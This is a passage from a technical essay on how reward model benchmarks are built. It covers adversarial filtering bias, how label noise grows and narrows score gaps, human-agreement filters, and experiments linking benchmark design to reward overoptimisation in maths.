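| Phi-3.5-Vision | none | 28.0 | 22.4 | 56.6 |
| InternVL2-8B | none | 35.6 | 41.1 | 59.0 |
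| Llama-3.2-90B | none | 42.6 | 57.3 | 61.7 |
| GPT-4o | none | 49.1 | 67.6 | 70.5 |

InternVL2-8B and Qwen2-VL-72B are one point apart on reasoning, but InternVL2-8B leads by 8 points on the hallucination pairs. Using a small Qwen model to filter those pairs may have lowered Qwen2-VL-72B's score. However, Phi-3.5-Vision was not used in the filter and scores nearly as low as the small Qwen model.

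The filter kept only pairs that Qwen2-VL-7B got wrong, yet the model scored 19% and 32% when Li, Wei and colleagues tested it again. Its judgments vary from run to run, so the filter also kept some pairs that the model got wrong by chance. A model that always got 62% of the pairs wrong and guessed at random on the rest would score 19%.

Scores this far below 50% are hard to interpret. Ten of the 11 open models do worse than random guessing on the average of the three parts. Li, Wei and colleagues also report that taking a majority vote over several verdicts helps GPT-4o but makes many open models worse, and they conclude that the benefit of extra computation depends on the model's capacity. A simpler explanation is that voting strengthens whatever tendency a model already has, and the filter selected pairs on which that tendency is usually wrong. If a model is right 40% of the time on a pair,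 a majority of five independent verdicts is right only 32% of the time.

In a test that excluded their filter models, Men and colleagues found that pairs that were hard for those models were also hard for others. The main results include the filter models, which have the three lowest planning scores of the 12 models (31.8%, 45.3% and 45.7%). One of them, Pixtral-12B, scored 19% on planning for web tasks but 77% on finding elements on a web page, the highest of any model. The filter used the three models' combined accuracy, so a pair that Pixtral got right and the other two got wrong could still count as medium or hard. Filtering this way can therefore make a filter model look better than it is, as well as worse.

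### Equally good models with unequal scores

Suppose a benchmark builder has 1,000 correctly labelled candidate items, and models A, B and C each get 800 of them right. The builder keeps only the 200 items that A gets wrong. B's mistakes are unrelated to A's, while C is related to A and also gets 60% of those 200 items wrong.

| Model | All 1,000 items | The 200 kept items |
|---|---|---|
| A (the filter) | 80% | 0% |
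| B (unrelated errors) | 80% | 80% |
| C (shares 60% of A's failures) | 80% | 40% |

C fails 120 of the 200 kept items, so it scores 40%. A much weaker model that got 600 of the 1,000 original items right would score 60% if its mistakes were unrelated to A's, and would rank above C. A model's score on the kept items is the share of A's failures that it gets right, so it depends on how similar the model is to A as well as on how good it is.

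Adding a second filter model helps only under some rules for choosing which items to keep. Suppose model D is also right on 80% of the items, and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the other three. If the builder keeps items that A and D both fail, about 40 items remain, A still scores 0% and C still scores 40%. Models related to D now score lower as well, so comparisons between the two families become fairer, but B keeps its advantage over both. If the builder instead keeps items that either A or D fails, 360 remain. A scores 44% on them, C scores 62% and B still scores 80%.

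VL-RewardBench uses the stricter rule, keeping only pairs that all four filter models fail. Li, Wei and colleagues argue that when several small models fail on the same pair, the failure probably reflects a fundamental limitation rather than a quirk of one model. The poor results of unrelated models support this argument, but it is weakened by the fact that three of the four filter models belong to the same series.

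It can be hard to guess which models share failures. Zeng and colleagues built a small extra set, filtered against ChatGPT, in which the instructions ask for deliberately unhelpful answers. With the same prompt, the March 2023 release of ChatGPT scored 85% on this set and the June release scored 20%. LLaMA-2, from a different company, scored 6%.

### Why wrong labels survive

LLMBar's item about the surface area of a cube passed the filter while its chosen answer was still wrong. The filter counted the item as hard because at least half of ChatGPT's verdicts favored the rejected answer, and the error was found only in the manual check.

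This happens because a filter model can disagree with a label in two ways: the model is wrong, or the label is. Suppose 2% of the candidate items have the wrong label and the filter model correctly identifies the better answer 95% of the time. The items it appears to fail consist of:

- correctly labelled items that it gets wrong, 0.98 × 0.05 = 4.9% of all candidates
- mislabelled items that it gets right, 0.02 × 0.95 = 1.9% of all candidates

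The builder keeps 6.8% of the candidates, and 1.9/6.8 = 28% of those are mislabelled. If $e$ is the share of wrong labels before filtering and $a$ is the filter model's accuracy, the share afterwards is

$$\frac{e\,a}{e\,a+(1-e)(1-a)}$$

With 2% wrong labels at the start, this gives:

| Filter | Wrong labels among kept items |
|---|---|
| One model, 70% accurate | 5% |
| One model, 80% accurate | 8% |
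| One model, 95% accurate | 28% |
| One model, 99% accurate | 67% |
| Two unrelated models, 95% accurate, both fail | 88% |

A better filter model makes fewer real mistakes, so bad labels make up a larger share of the items it appears to fail. Requiring two strong models to fail raises that share much further. Real models share some mistakes, which would bring the share below 88%, but it would still be higher than with one model.

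Label noise also brings scores closer together. If 28% of the labels are wrong, a new model that is 95% accurate would score about 70%, and one that is 60% accurate would score about 54%, so the 35-point gap between them shrinks by more than half. No model could score above 72% without sometimes preferring the worse answer.

VL-RewardBench shows that a filtered set can need a lot of checking. People discarded 2,853 of the 3,785 filtered pairs, although the Gemini models' results on random pairs suggest that most labels in the source data were sound. In some discarded pairs, the label was arbitrary rather than wrong, because both answers were correct and differed only in style, or because the image was too poor to settle the question. The filter keeps such pairs too, since models cannot reliably match an arbitrary label.

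### Evidence from other language benchmarks

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) ran the most thorough test of adversarial filtering, in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They used each of 18 language models in turn as the filter on two natural language inference datasets and two sets of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations.

The AFLite filter turns each item into a list of numbers taken from the filter model. It then trains many simple classifiers on the task, each on a different random part of the training data. AFLite removes an item if enough of these classifiers get it right, and repeats the process until it finds few new items to remove. Phang and colleagues tested models that they had trained separately from the ones used for filtering.

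Stronger filters generally lowered every model's score. On MNLI, an inference dataset with three possible labels, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%. Guessing would score about 33%.

The models' ranking changed from filter to filter, even when Phang and colleagues ignored models that shared a base with the filter. They suggest that filtered data may be unreliable for comparing models, or that the scores may have become so close that small random differences change the ranking. The second explanation seems likely to account for much of the result on the inference datasets, where the strongest filters narrowed the scores to a range of about 10 points. On the multiple-choice questions, better models still tended to rank higher.

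The bias against models related to the filter was more consistent. A tested model built from the same base model as the filter almost always fell several places, and it never rose. The same bias can occur when people write the items. Crowd workers wrote the later rounds of ANLI, another inference dataset, to make versions of RoBERTa-Large fail, and a separately trained RoBERTa-Large scored well below chance on them.

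Phang and colleagues also had the votes of the five people who labelled each inference item. These labellers agreed less on items selected by stronger filters, as expected from the calculation above. The researchers couldn't tell whether these items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, and labellers can disagree without the label being wrong. But a benchmark that counts only the majority label as correct scores all three kinds of item the same way.

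These models were small by current standards, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and they learned each task from thousands of examples. Judge models usually get only a prompt, so the effects may be larger or smaller for them.

Filtered reward model benchmarks can still predict how well judges select answers or guide agents. Li, Wei and colleagues had six judges choose among eight answers to questions from MMMU-Pro, a set of exam questions with images. The judges' accuracy correlated with their VL-RewardBench scores at above 0.9. Some of VL-RewardBench's unfiltered reasoning pairs also use MMMU-Pro questions, which may explain part of the correlation. Men and colleagues found a correlation of 0.98 between five judges' benchmark scores and how well they guided an agent through 100 web tasks. None of the five was used to filter the benchmark, so we can't tell from this result whether it ranks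 the filter models fairly.

### Making the filter fairer

The simplest precaution is to use filter models from different developers. *ARCH-B* (2026), a benchmark for image-and-text models, tested models from Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on 2,200 candidate questions and sent the 1,013 that at most half of the models answered correctly to manual review. *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a set of accounting tasks, chose the hardest groups of tasks by the average score of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. This is reasonably fair among the three companies but favors models from any other company. Phang and colleagues suggest that combining filter models could reduce the bias against any one of them, at a higher cost, but they expect the combined filter to still select items on which people disagree.

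Filters weaker than the models under test let through fewer wrong labels, as the table shows, and make it less likely that the strongest models helped choose the items they are tested on. Li, Wei and colleagues add that items chosen because the best current models fail on them may soon be out of date. Their own benchmark has lasted fairly well. In results that Yang and colleagues published in 2026, GPT-5 scored 75.0% on it and Gemini 2.5 Pro 70.5%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the successor to one of the filter models, scored 66.7%, above GPT-4o's original 62.4%.

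Yang and colleagues' own 4-billion-parameter reward model scored 82.2%, but high scores from trained reward models need to be checked for overlap between the training data and the benchmark. Li, Fan and colleagues found that 326 of the 1,247 released pairs also appear in the training set of RLAIF-V, one of the source datasets. Models trained on that set scored 80% on the shared pairs, compared with 60 to 64% for models that had never seen it. On the other 921 pairs, they scored no higher than the other models. The filter can't prevent this, because a pair that small models failed in 2024 is easy for a later model that has trained on the answer.

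Keeping only items of middling difficulty removes many of the defective ones. *LongZero* (2026), a method for generating training questions about long documents, found that the questions a model always failed were often defective, for example because two documents gave conflicting values. It keeps a question only if the model has answered it correctly at least once and incorrectly at least once. Of the 1,013 questions sent to review in ARCH-B, 610 had been answered correctly by two of the four models, and only 147 by none. Some of the discarded questions may have been sound but very hard.

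Checking labels after the filter matters more than checking them before. In the example with 28% wrong labels, reviewers who caught nine out of ten errors would reduce the share to about 4%, still twice the original 2%. The work is manageable because the filter has already discarded most candidates. At the 65 seconds per pair that Li, Wei and colleagues report, one pass through their 3,785 pairs would take about 68 hours.

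The filter models' scores still can't be compared fairly with those of other models. Phang and colleagues recommend testing a wide range of models and not using the filter models to measure how hard the benchmark is. Benchmark builders can also publish scores on a random sample of the unfiltered items, with labels checked in the same way. A model that ranks near the top on the random sample but near the bottom on the filtered items may make the same errors as the filter models.

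### Filters in the reward model benchmarks of 2026

Some newer reward model benchmarks avoid keeping outright failures. For example, *PRMB* uses moderate quality gaps. *Video Understanding Reward Modeling* (2026), like JudgeBench, selects questions by whether the models that wrote the answers got them right.

*F²DR* (Xiong, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,070 pairs for systems that answer a question by planning and running many searches. Three models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B-Thinking, scored every answer several times, and their majority vote decided which answer was better. Xiong and colleagues removed pairs with a large score gap as too easy. Human reviewers rechecked pairs with a very small gap, and the researchers removed those where the reviewers couldn't tell which answer was better. Five experts then reviewed the pairs blind under a separate scoring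 system, so that the benchmark didn't depend only on the scores used to select the pairs.

Here the filter models decided the labels, so the benchmark should be biased in their favour. When Xiong and colleagues gave 16 models their scoring instructions, DeepSeek-R1 scored highest at 85.8%, followed by Qwen3-235B-Thinking at 75.0%, while GPT-5 scored 69.3%. With 1,070 pairs, the standard error is under 1.5 points, so DeepSeek-R1's lead isn't due to chance. DeepSeek-R1 may be unusually good at this task, but it is at least as likely that it did well by agreeing with its own earlier scores. The blind review can remove pairs with clearly wrong labels, but it may not remove this advantage on close pairs, where experts could reasonably accept either answer.

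*ToolPRMBench* (2026), which tests reward models on the individual steps of agents that use software tools, filters in the opposite direction. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 each judge whether the chosen step is strictly better. The benchmark keeps an item if all three judge it better and drops it if none does, and people check some of the rest. On a sample of 100 verified items, human judgements matched the labels 96% of the time. In the earlier example, keeping only the items on which the 95% accurate model agrees with the label would cut the share of wrong labels from 2% to 0.1%. But that model would score 100% on the remaining items, so the benchmark could no longer distinguish it from a better one.

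## Human-labelled pairs: filtering by agreement and by size of preference

Before RewardBench, most labels for testing reward models came from people. Lambert and colleagues gathered four of these older test sets in a section called Prior Sets. The largest has 9,000 pairs of summaries from OpenAI's *Learning to Summarize* project. Anthropic's Helpful set has 6,192 pairs of chatbot replies, Stanford Human Preferences has 1,741 pairs of replies from online forums, and a small Anthropic set has 221 pairs. Lambert and colleagues gave the section half the weight of the others, partly because the data is noisy. According to earlier work they cite, accuracy on such data reaches at most 60 to 70%.

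### How label noise shrinks the scores

Let $a$ be the share of pairs on which a reward model prefers the better answer, and $\varepsilon$ the share of pairs with the wrong label. If the wrong labels fall at random, the model matches the label when both are right or both are wrong:

$$\text{observed accuracy} = a(1-\varepsilon) + (1-a)\varepsilon = \varepsilon + a(1-2\varepsilon)$$

With 30% wrong labels, a reward model that is right 95% of the time scores 68%, and one that is right 85% of the time scores 64%. The wrong labels multiply the 10-point gap between them by $1-2\varepsilon$, which leaves 4 points. If the two models' results are independent, detecting the 10-point gap at 1.96 standard errors takes about 67 cleanly labelled items, while detecting the 4-point gap takes about 1,080 items with the noisy labels.

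Shared habits among labellers can favour one reward model over another, whereas random noise only makes their order harder to see. If labellers tend to pick the longer answer, for example, a reward model that also scores longer answers higher can beat a more accurate one. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on labeller disagreement, separates random from systematic variation and traces both to the data, the task and the labellers.

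Scores on Prior Sets don't fit a simple 70% ceiling. RM-Mistral-7B averages 75.3%, and several other reward models average about 75%. The average gives the set of 221 pairs as much weight as the set of 9,000, so 70% on three sets and 91% on the smallest would be enough. The ceiling can also be higher than the rate at which labellers agree. If 80% of people prefer the same answer on every pair, two people agree only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, but a model that always picks the popular answer matches a random person 80% of the time. In general, if two labellers agree at a rate $A$, the highest achievable accuracy against one person's labels lies between

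$$A \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

It reaches the upper limit when people split in the same proportion on every pair, as in the example. For agreement of 60 to 70%, the upper limit is 72 to 82%.

Some scores are also too low for random noise to explain. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, scored as a DPO model, averages 41.2%, so it must reward something the labellers disliked.

### PPE's single votes

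Besides its correctness items, PPE has 16,038 pairs with votes from 6,120 Chatbot Arena users. Frick and colleagues sampled 50,000 comparisons so that 20 chatbots appeared about equally often. They removed duplicates, personal information and potentially harmful conversations, then took a random sample of the rest. They leave out ties when calculating accuracy, but they don't filter out weak preferences. Each pair has only one vote, so they can't tell whether other users would have agreed.

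Frick and colleagues say the large number of votes mitigates individual label noise. The votes do make the scores precise, with a standard error below 1 point even on the 5,195 hard prompts, but more pairs don't change the factor $1-2\varepsilon$, so the gaps between reward models stay compressed. The table shows some of the hard-prompt results from *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, an online summary by Frick, Li and colleagues. The last column compares each scorer's ranking of the 20 chatbots with the users' ranking.

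| Scorer | Accuracy on votes (%) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of judge models | 68.6 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4o (judge) | 67.7 | 0.96 |
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6 | 0.93 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4 | 0.88 |
| NaiveVerbosityModel | 59.8 | 0.34 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1 | 0.69 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6 | 0.95 |

NaiveVerbosityModel apparently just scores longer answers higher, yet on these votes it beats the OffsetBias model, which came second among the trained reward models on PPE's correctness items. Longer answers to hard prompts may often be better, so this isn't all bias. Still, part of a reward model's score on these votes comes from preferring longer answers.

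Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B has the lowest accuracy in the table but ranks the chatbots almost exactly as users do. Its errors on single pairs evidently cancel out over the hundreds of votes for each chatbot. That doesn't help much in training, where a reward model has to grade individual answers. When Frick and colleagues trained chatbots with nine reward models, accuracy on the votes was the best predictor of the results, while the rank correlations had almost no relationship with them.

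Across the nine models, accuracy on the hard prompts correlates at about 0.7 with the trained chatbots' ratings, calculated from the published tables. The correlation for the correctness items is about 0.6, but nine models are too few to tell whether the difference is real. The ratings also came from Chatbot Arena users, who presumably have similar tastes to the benchmark's voters. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the ratings for style, the human votes predicted them slightly less well, while the correctness items predicted them as well as before.

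### Several votes and a scale of strength

A builder who collects several votes on each pair can drop the pairs on which people disagree. HelpSteer3-Preference is a training set rather than a benchmark, but its filters are a useful example. Wang and colleagues had three to five people compare each pair of answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The scale has no zero, so labellers must prefer one answer unless they mark both as invalid, which removes the pair.

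Wang and colleagues keep the three votes closest to each other. If those three span more than 2 points, they drop the pair. Otherwise, they round the average of the three votes to the nearest whole number. Pairs whose average rounds to zero stay in the published data, but they don't train reward models on them. The table shows how these rules treat four sets of votes.

| Votes | Closest three | Result |
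|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 3 | 2, 2, 3 | second answer better (2) |
| −1, −1, 1 | −1, −1, 1 | rounds to 0, not used in training |
| −3, −1, 2, 3 | −1, 2, 3 | dropped, because the votes span 4 points |
| −3, −2, 2, 2, 3 | 2, 2, 3 | second answer better (2) |

The first and last pairs get the same label, although two of the five people who rated the last pair clearly preferred the other answer. The rule about the span can never remove a pair with five valid votes, because at least three of the five must favour the same answer, and votes for the same answer differ by at most 2 points. The rule becomes more lenient with more votes. If everyone voted at random, it would keep 28% of pairs with three votes, 67% of those with four and all of those with five.

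The selection also inflates measures of agreement. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is how often two labellers agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. With two equally common labels, 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70. Li and colleagues report an average of 0.70 on 100 items from VL-RewardBench, with individual pairs of labellers ranging from 0.56 to 0.90. They use this sample to check agreement, not to filter the items.

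For data on a scale, a weighted kappa counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports weighted kappa at each stage of filtering for the predecessor of HelpSteer3-Preference. It was 0.489 for the raw votes. Keeping the closest three votes and dropping the 10% of pairs whose votes spanned too wide a range raised it to 0.843, and dropping the pairs that rounded to zero raised it to 0.878. The 0.890 reported for HelpSteer3-Preference also covers only the votes kept after filtering. A new labeller's agreement with the others would probably be close to the raw figure.

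A builder could also filter by strength, for instance keeping only pairs whose average score is at least 2 in either direction. But people use the scale differently. In HelpSteer3-Preference, one company's labellers scored the general, science and programming pairs, and their averages cluster near −2 and 2. Averages for the multilingual pairs, which another company's labellers scored, cluster near zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first company may have trained its labellers to give stronger judgements, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and so produced more similar answers. If the first explanation is right, filtering by strength would discard many multilingual pairs just because of who labelled them.

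### Checking labels after the fact

*PRMB* uses agreement to check its labels rather than to choose its items. The labels come from how the pairs were made, since a language model was told to write each rejected reply so that it was subtly worse than the counsellor's. *PRMB* also removed replies of very unusual length. Three therapists checked 200 pairs and had to choose one reply in each.

Individually they agreed with 86%, 92% and 94% of the labels. All three made the same choice on 84% of the pairs, and their majority matched the label on 96%. Taken as exact, these figures have only one solution:

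| Therapists who rejected the label | Pairs |
|---|---|
| None | 160 |
| One | 32 |
| Two | 0 |
| All three | 8 |

The eight labels that all three therapists rejected are probably wrong, which would put label noise at about 4%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 8%. The other 32 pairs look more like close calls or lapses by one person. A filter that required all three therapists to agree with the label would remove both groups.

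Even when agreement is high, a reward model could get the items right for different reasons than the therapists. They may have noticed poor counselling, while the model could be recognising a language model's writing.

*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) checked RewardBench's labels on the 50 items that the ten best models missed most often. Three people labelled each item, and the majority agreed with RewardBench on 49 of the 50 (98%). This is encouraging because wrong labels should be unusually common among items that good models fail, although with only 50 items the true agreement rate could be as low as 90%.

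By contrast, Land and Bikel flagged 13% of RewardBench's Chat items and 10% of its Chat Hard items, leaving out items on which the language models all gave the same answer. In one flagged item, the chosen answer to a question about business etiquette in Japan says that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. Some of the other flagged items have no single best answer. A vote among three people may not expose such an item, because people who have to choose will still produce a majority, which may match the label.

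### What stricter filters remove

A stricter filter leaves fewer wrong labels, but also fewer difficult pairs. Suppose the candidate pairs divide equally into three groups: close calls, where 55% of people prefer the more popular answer; intermediate pairs, where 75% do; and clear pairs, where 95% do. A label counts as wrong if it favours the less popular answer. The last two columns give the scores of two reward models. Model A always prefers the more popular answer, while model B does so only on clear pairs and guesses on the rest.

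| Labelling rule | Pairs kept | Wrong labels | Clear pairs among those kept | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote | 100% | 25% | 33% | 75.0% | 65.0% |
| Majority of three | 100% | 20% | 33% | 80.4% | 66.4% |
| Three votes, all the same | 52% | 7% | 55% | 93.1% | 77.6% |
| Five votes, all the same | 36% | 2% | 72% | 98.2% | 85.8% |

The gap between the two models grows from 10 points with one vote to 15.5 with three matching votes, then falls to 12.4 with five. It grows at first because removing wrong labels widens it more than losing close pairs narrows it. With five votes, nearly three quarters of the remaining pairs are clear ones that both models get right. A benchmark of 100 pairs would also take about 1,390 votes with the five-vote rule, compared with about 580 with the three-vote rule.

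A stricter filter would leave items like RewardBench's chat pairs, most of which match a strong model's answer with a weak one's. RewardBench also includes 28 MT-Bench pairs in which the chosen answer was rated 10 and the rejected one 1. Almost nobody would dispute those labels, but the pairs do little to separate good reward models. RMB and *PRMB* instead set an upper limit on the quality gap, which keeps the harder pairs but makes checking the labels more important.

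Filtering by agreement involves the same trade-off when the judges are models instead of people. RewardBench 2 drops the Factuality items on which two judge models disagree, and some of those may be sound items where one judge missed a subtle error in a response.

Requiring unanimity also doesn't remove mistakes that every labeller makes. If an answer contains a well-hidden error, all five people may miss it and prefer that answer. The table's figure of 2% wrong labels is based on independent votes, so it is too low where labellers tend to miss the same errors.

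### What people disagree about

The case for filtering is strongest if disagreement mostly comes from mistakes. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets with several labels per pair, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, labellers preferred different answers and at least one preference was more than slight.

They then sorted samples of these pairs by cause. The table shows the main causes in percent. A pair can have more than one.

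| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or level of detail | 38 | 44 |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20 | 32 |
| Unclear prompt | 20 | 22 |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14 | 22 |
| Technical level | 10 | 10 |
| Errors in an answer | 14 | 24 |

One prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer lists factors to consider in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. More careful labelling wouldn't settle which is better. Another prompt, which tells the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server (a kind of database software), can be read in two ways. One answer describes the server's qualities in the first person, and the other displays a command line and waits.

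Errors contribute to at most a quarter of the disagreements in either dataset. The percentages are rough because the researchers who sorted the pairs agreed only moderately (kappa of about 0.6). But most of the pairs that an agreement filter removes seem to reflect differences in taste or interpretation, which the noise formula wrongly treats as mistakes. Some of these pairs could be kept by adding the missing information to the prompt, much as RMGAP describes the user's situation.

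Zhang and colleagues recommend testing general ability only on pairs with high agreement, to be fair to developers who have chosen a consistent policy, such as refusing a request if any user might consider it unsafe. On MultiPref, a judge model named a winner in 74% of the pairs on which people disagreed, about as often as in the pairs on which they agreed. When people disagreed about a pair in which one answer complied with a doubtful request and the other refused, the judge preferred the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. A chatbot that refused as its developer intended would therefore lose points on questions with no agreed answer.

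The same reasoning applies to a reward model benchmark that labels divided pairs by majority vote. Land and Bikel make a related argument that items with no single best answer are acceptable in training data, where noise averages out over many examples, but poor for ranking models. Both arguments are convincing for a benchmark that reports one accuracy figure. However, a benchmark that leaves out divided pairs can't show how a reward model treats them, and they made up more than a third of MultiPref.

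### Keeping the votes instead of a single label

Reward models often score two answers too far apart when annotators disagree about which is better. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on averaged HelpSteer2 ratings and measured the gap between its scores for the two answers in each pair. The average gap was 1.57 points where people agreed on the better answer and 1.22 where they were divided. Reinforcement learning with this reward model would push a language model towards one side's taste almost as strongly as towards an answer that everyone prefers.

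Zhang and colleagues' alternative is to train a reward model to predict the spread of people's opinions. It gives each answer a mean score $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. For answers A and B, the difference $D$ between the scores that a random person would give follows

$$D \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\mu_A-\mu_B,\ \sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B\right)$$

where $\rho$ allows for people giving similar answers similar scores. A difference of less than 0.5 either way predicts a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 a slight preference, and more than 1.5 a significant one. Training adjusts the means and deviations until these predicted shares are close to the labellers' actual votes.

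Suppose two pairs both have a mean difference of 0.4. In the first pair, the standard deviation of $D$ is 0.3, so 63% of people call the pair a tie and nearly all the others slightly prefer A. In the second pair, the standard deviation is 3, so 36% significantly prefer A and 26% significantly prefer B. A scalar reward model that learned only the means would treat the two pairs identically.

On MultiPref, this model matched individual labels 66.4% of the time, almost the same as an ordinary reward model's 66.3%, but it was better at recognising divided pairs. Given one divided pair and one agreed pair, it identified the divided one 62% of the time. Ordinary reward models, judged by how close their two scores were for each pair, did so only 40 to 49% of the time. The 62% result is still modest, but ordinary accuracy would not have shown the improvement.

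*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) also used MultiPref, which has four votes per pair, and trained a reward model to give larger score gaps to pairs with more agreement. The model scored 3.0 points higher on RewardBench 2 than one trained with the ordinary Bradley-Terry method, and it matched that model's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. Using the labellers' own ratings of a preference as slight or clear, instead of agreement, gave a gain of only 0.6 points, which could have been due to chance. Agreement between several people may therefore indicate the size of a preference better than one person's rating does, which is another reason for caution about filters based on stated strength.

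A benchmark could also keep the votes. It could use the Bradley-Terry formula to turn a reward model's scores into a probability $P$ that the first answer is preferred, then penalize the model by $(P-v)^2$, where $v$ is the share of people who prefer that answer. A reward model would then lose points on the necklace example if $P$ were close to 0 or 1. But $v$ is hard to measure. When 75% of people prefer an answer, four votes fail to give it a majority 26% of the time, so each pair would need many more votes than the three to five that HelpSteer3-Preference collected.

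## Experiments that change how the items are built

Artifacts and label noise are reasons to think some ways of building items are better than others, but they don't show how much the difference matters to someone choosing a reward model. To find out, researchers can build the items in several ways, test the same reward models on each version, and see which scores best predict how well the models work in use.

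### Sixteen ways to build maths items

In 2025, Kim and five co-authors, all from the RewardMATH team, ran this experiment for maths. They scored nine scalar reward models from several developers and five process reward models on 16 versions of a test, all based on the MATH500 problems that RewardBench uses. The versions differed in who wrote the correct and wrong solutions, how many of each there were, and how a win was counted.

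Each version was judged mainly by how well it tracked overoptimisation, in which further optimisation keeps raising the reward model's scores while the answers get worse.

To measure this, each reward model picked its favourite from up to 1,024 sampled solutions to each problem. As the number of samples $N$ grows, the picks move further from the language model's ordinary output, by a distance of $x=\sqrt{\log N-(N-1)/N}$. Let $f(x)$ be a curve fitted to the share of picks that are correct, and $g(x)$ a curve fitted to the reward model's own scores. The degree of overoptimisation is the area between the curves, relative to the area under the first:

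$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x)-g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

Here $k$ is the largest distance reached, and $\gamma$ is 0 when the two curves coincide. With solutions from MetaMATH-Mistral-7B, a small maths model, $\gamma$ ranged from 0.42 for Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B to 0.99 for Oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b. Measuring $\gamma$ takes over 500,000 scored solutions per reward model, so a small benchmark that predicts it would save a lot of computation.

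The table shows seven of the 16 designs. The last three columns give squared correlations between the benchmark scores and three outcomes for MetaMATH-Mistral-7B: $\gamma$, accuracy with best-of-64 sampling, and accuracy after reinforcement learning. The figures for the last two outcomes are calculated from the published scores. Only ten of the reward models have reinforcement learning results.

| Correct solutions | Wrong solutions | What counts | γ | Best of 64 | Reinforcement learning |
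|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One by a person | One by GPT-4, from RewardBench | the pair | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One by GPT-4, from RewardBench | the pair | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a random model | the pair | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | Three from random models | beating all three | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| One by GPT-4o, in three styles | One by GPT-4o, in three styles | average of nine pairs | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
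| Three from random models | Three from random models | all correct above all wrong | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Three from random models | Three from random models | average of nine pairs | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.83 |

RewardBench's own pairs, in the first row, predict almost nothing. Kim and co-authors attribute this to differences between the chosen and rejected responses other than correctness, especially length. The human solutions average 219 tokens and the machine-written ones 407.

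When GPT-4o rewrote the correct solutions and the wrong ones stayed the same, Oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b's score fell from 95% to 20%, while GRM-Gemma-2B's rose from 67% to 98%. In best-of-64 sampling, these models chose a correct solution only 26% and 30% of the time, respectively. The best model at this task, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B, chose correctly 56% of the time and scored 80% on both versions of the test.

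Drawing the wrong solutions from several models also helped, but it didn't make up for having humans write the correct solutions and models write the wrong ones. When GPT-4o's rewrites were the correct solutions, the squared correlation with $\gamma$ ranged from 0.50 to 0.75 across the single models used to write all the wrong solutions. It rose to 0.82 when the wrong solutions came from randomly chosen models, and a second random draw gave the same figure. When the correct solutions were human-written, the figure for randomly chosen models was 0.25, and two of the four single models did slightly better.

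More comparisons per problem improved the prediction of $\gamma$, but only when the solutions really differed. Three wrong solutions from different models gave 0.92, while one wrong GPT-4o solution in three styles gave 0.21. The design in the fifth row of the table, copied from RM-Bench, also predicted $\gamma$ less well than the mixed designs. This isn't a fair test of everything RM-Bench is designed to do, since a reward model choosing among one maths model's solutions seldom has to compare very different styles.

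The columns for $\gamma$ and best-of-64 are nearly identical, as expected, since $\gamma$ is measured with best-of-N sampling on the same problems. Reinforcement learning is the more independent test. It confirms that RewardBench's pairs are a poor guide, but it gives little support for using more comparisons, since the figure rises only from 0.73 with one wrong solution to 0.74 with three.

### When the best predictor of overoptimisation is not the best benchmark

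Kim and co-authors warn against choosing whichever design tracks overoptimisation most closely. The last two rows of the table use the same solutions, but requiring every correct solution to outscore every wrong one predicts $\gamma$ better, while averaging the nine pairs predicts reinforcement learning better (0.83 against 0.74). They suggest that reinforcement learning needs stable scores more than a perfect ranking. They also cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

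The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is weak. The ten language models trained with reinforcement learning all scored between 26.0% and 30.2% on 500 problems, each with a standard error of about 2 points. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the language model and nine reward models, the same two designs give 0.82 and 0.78, which is the same order, but the gap could easily be due to chance.

They also tested the averaged three-against-three design outside maths, using nine scalar reward models and best-of-16 sampling. For code, it predicted the best-of-16 results better than RewardBench or RM-Bench did. For safety, its squared correlation with the results wasn't significant, although the rank correlation was above 0.6, and RM-Bench's scores had a strong negative correlation with them. A judge model decided which safety responses were acceptable, so the safety results are less reliable than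 those for maths and code.

### A setting with a known true reward

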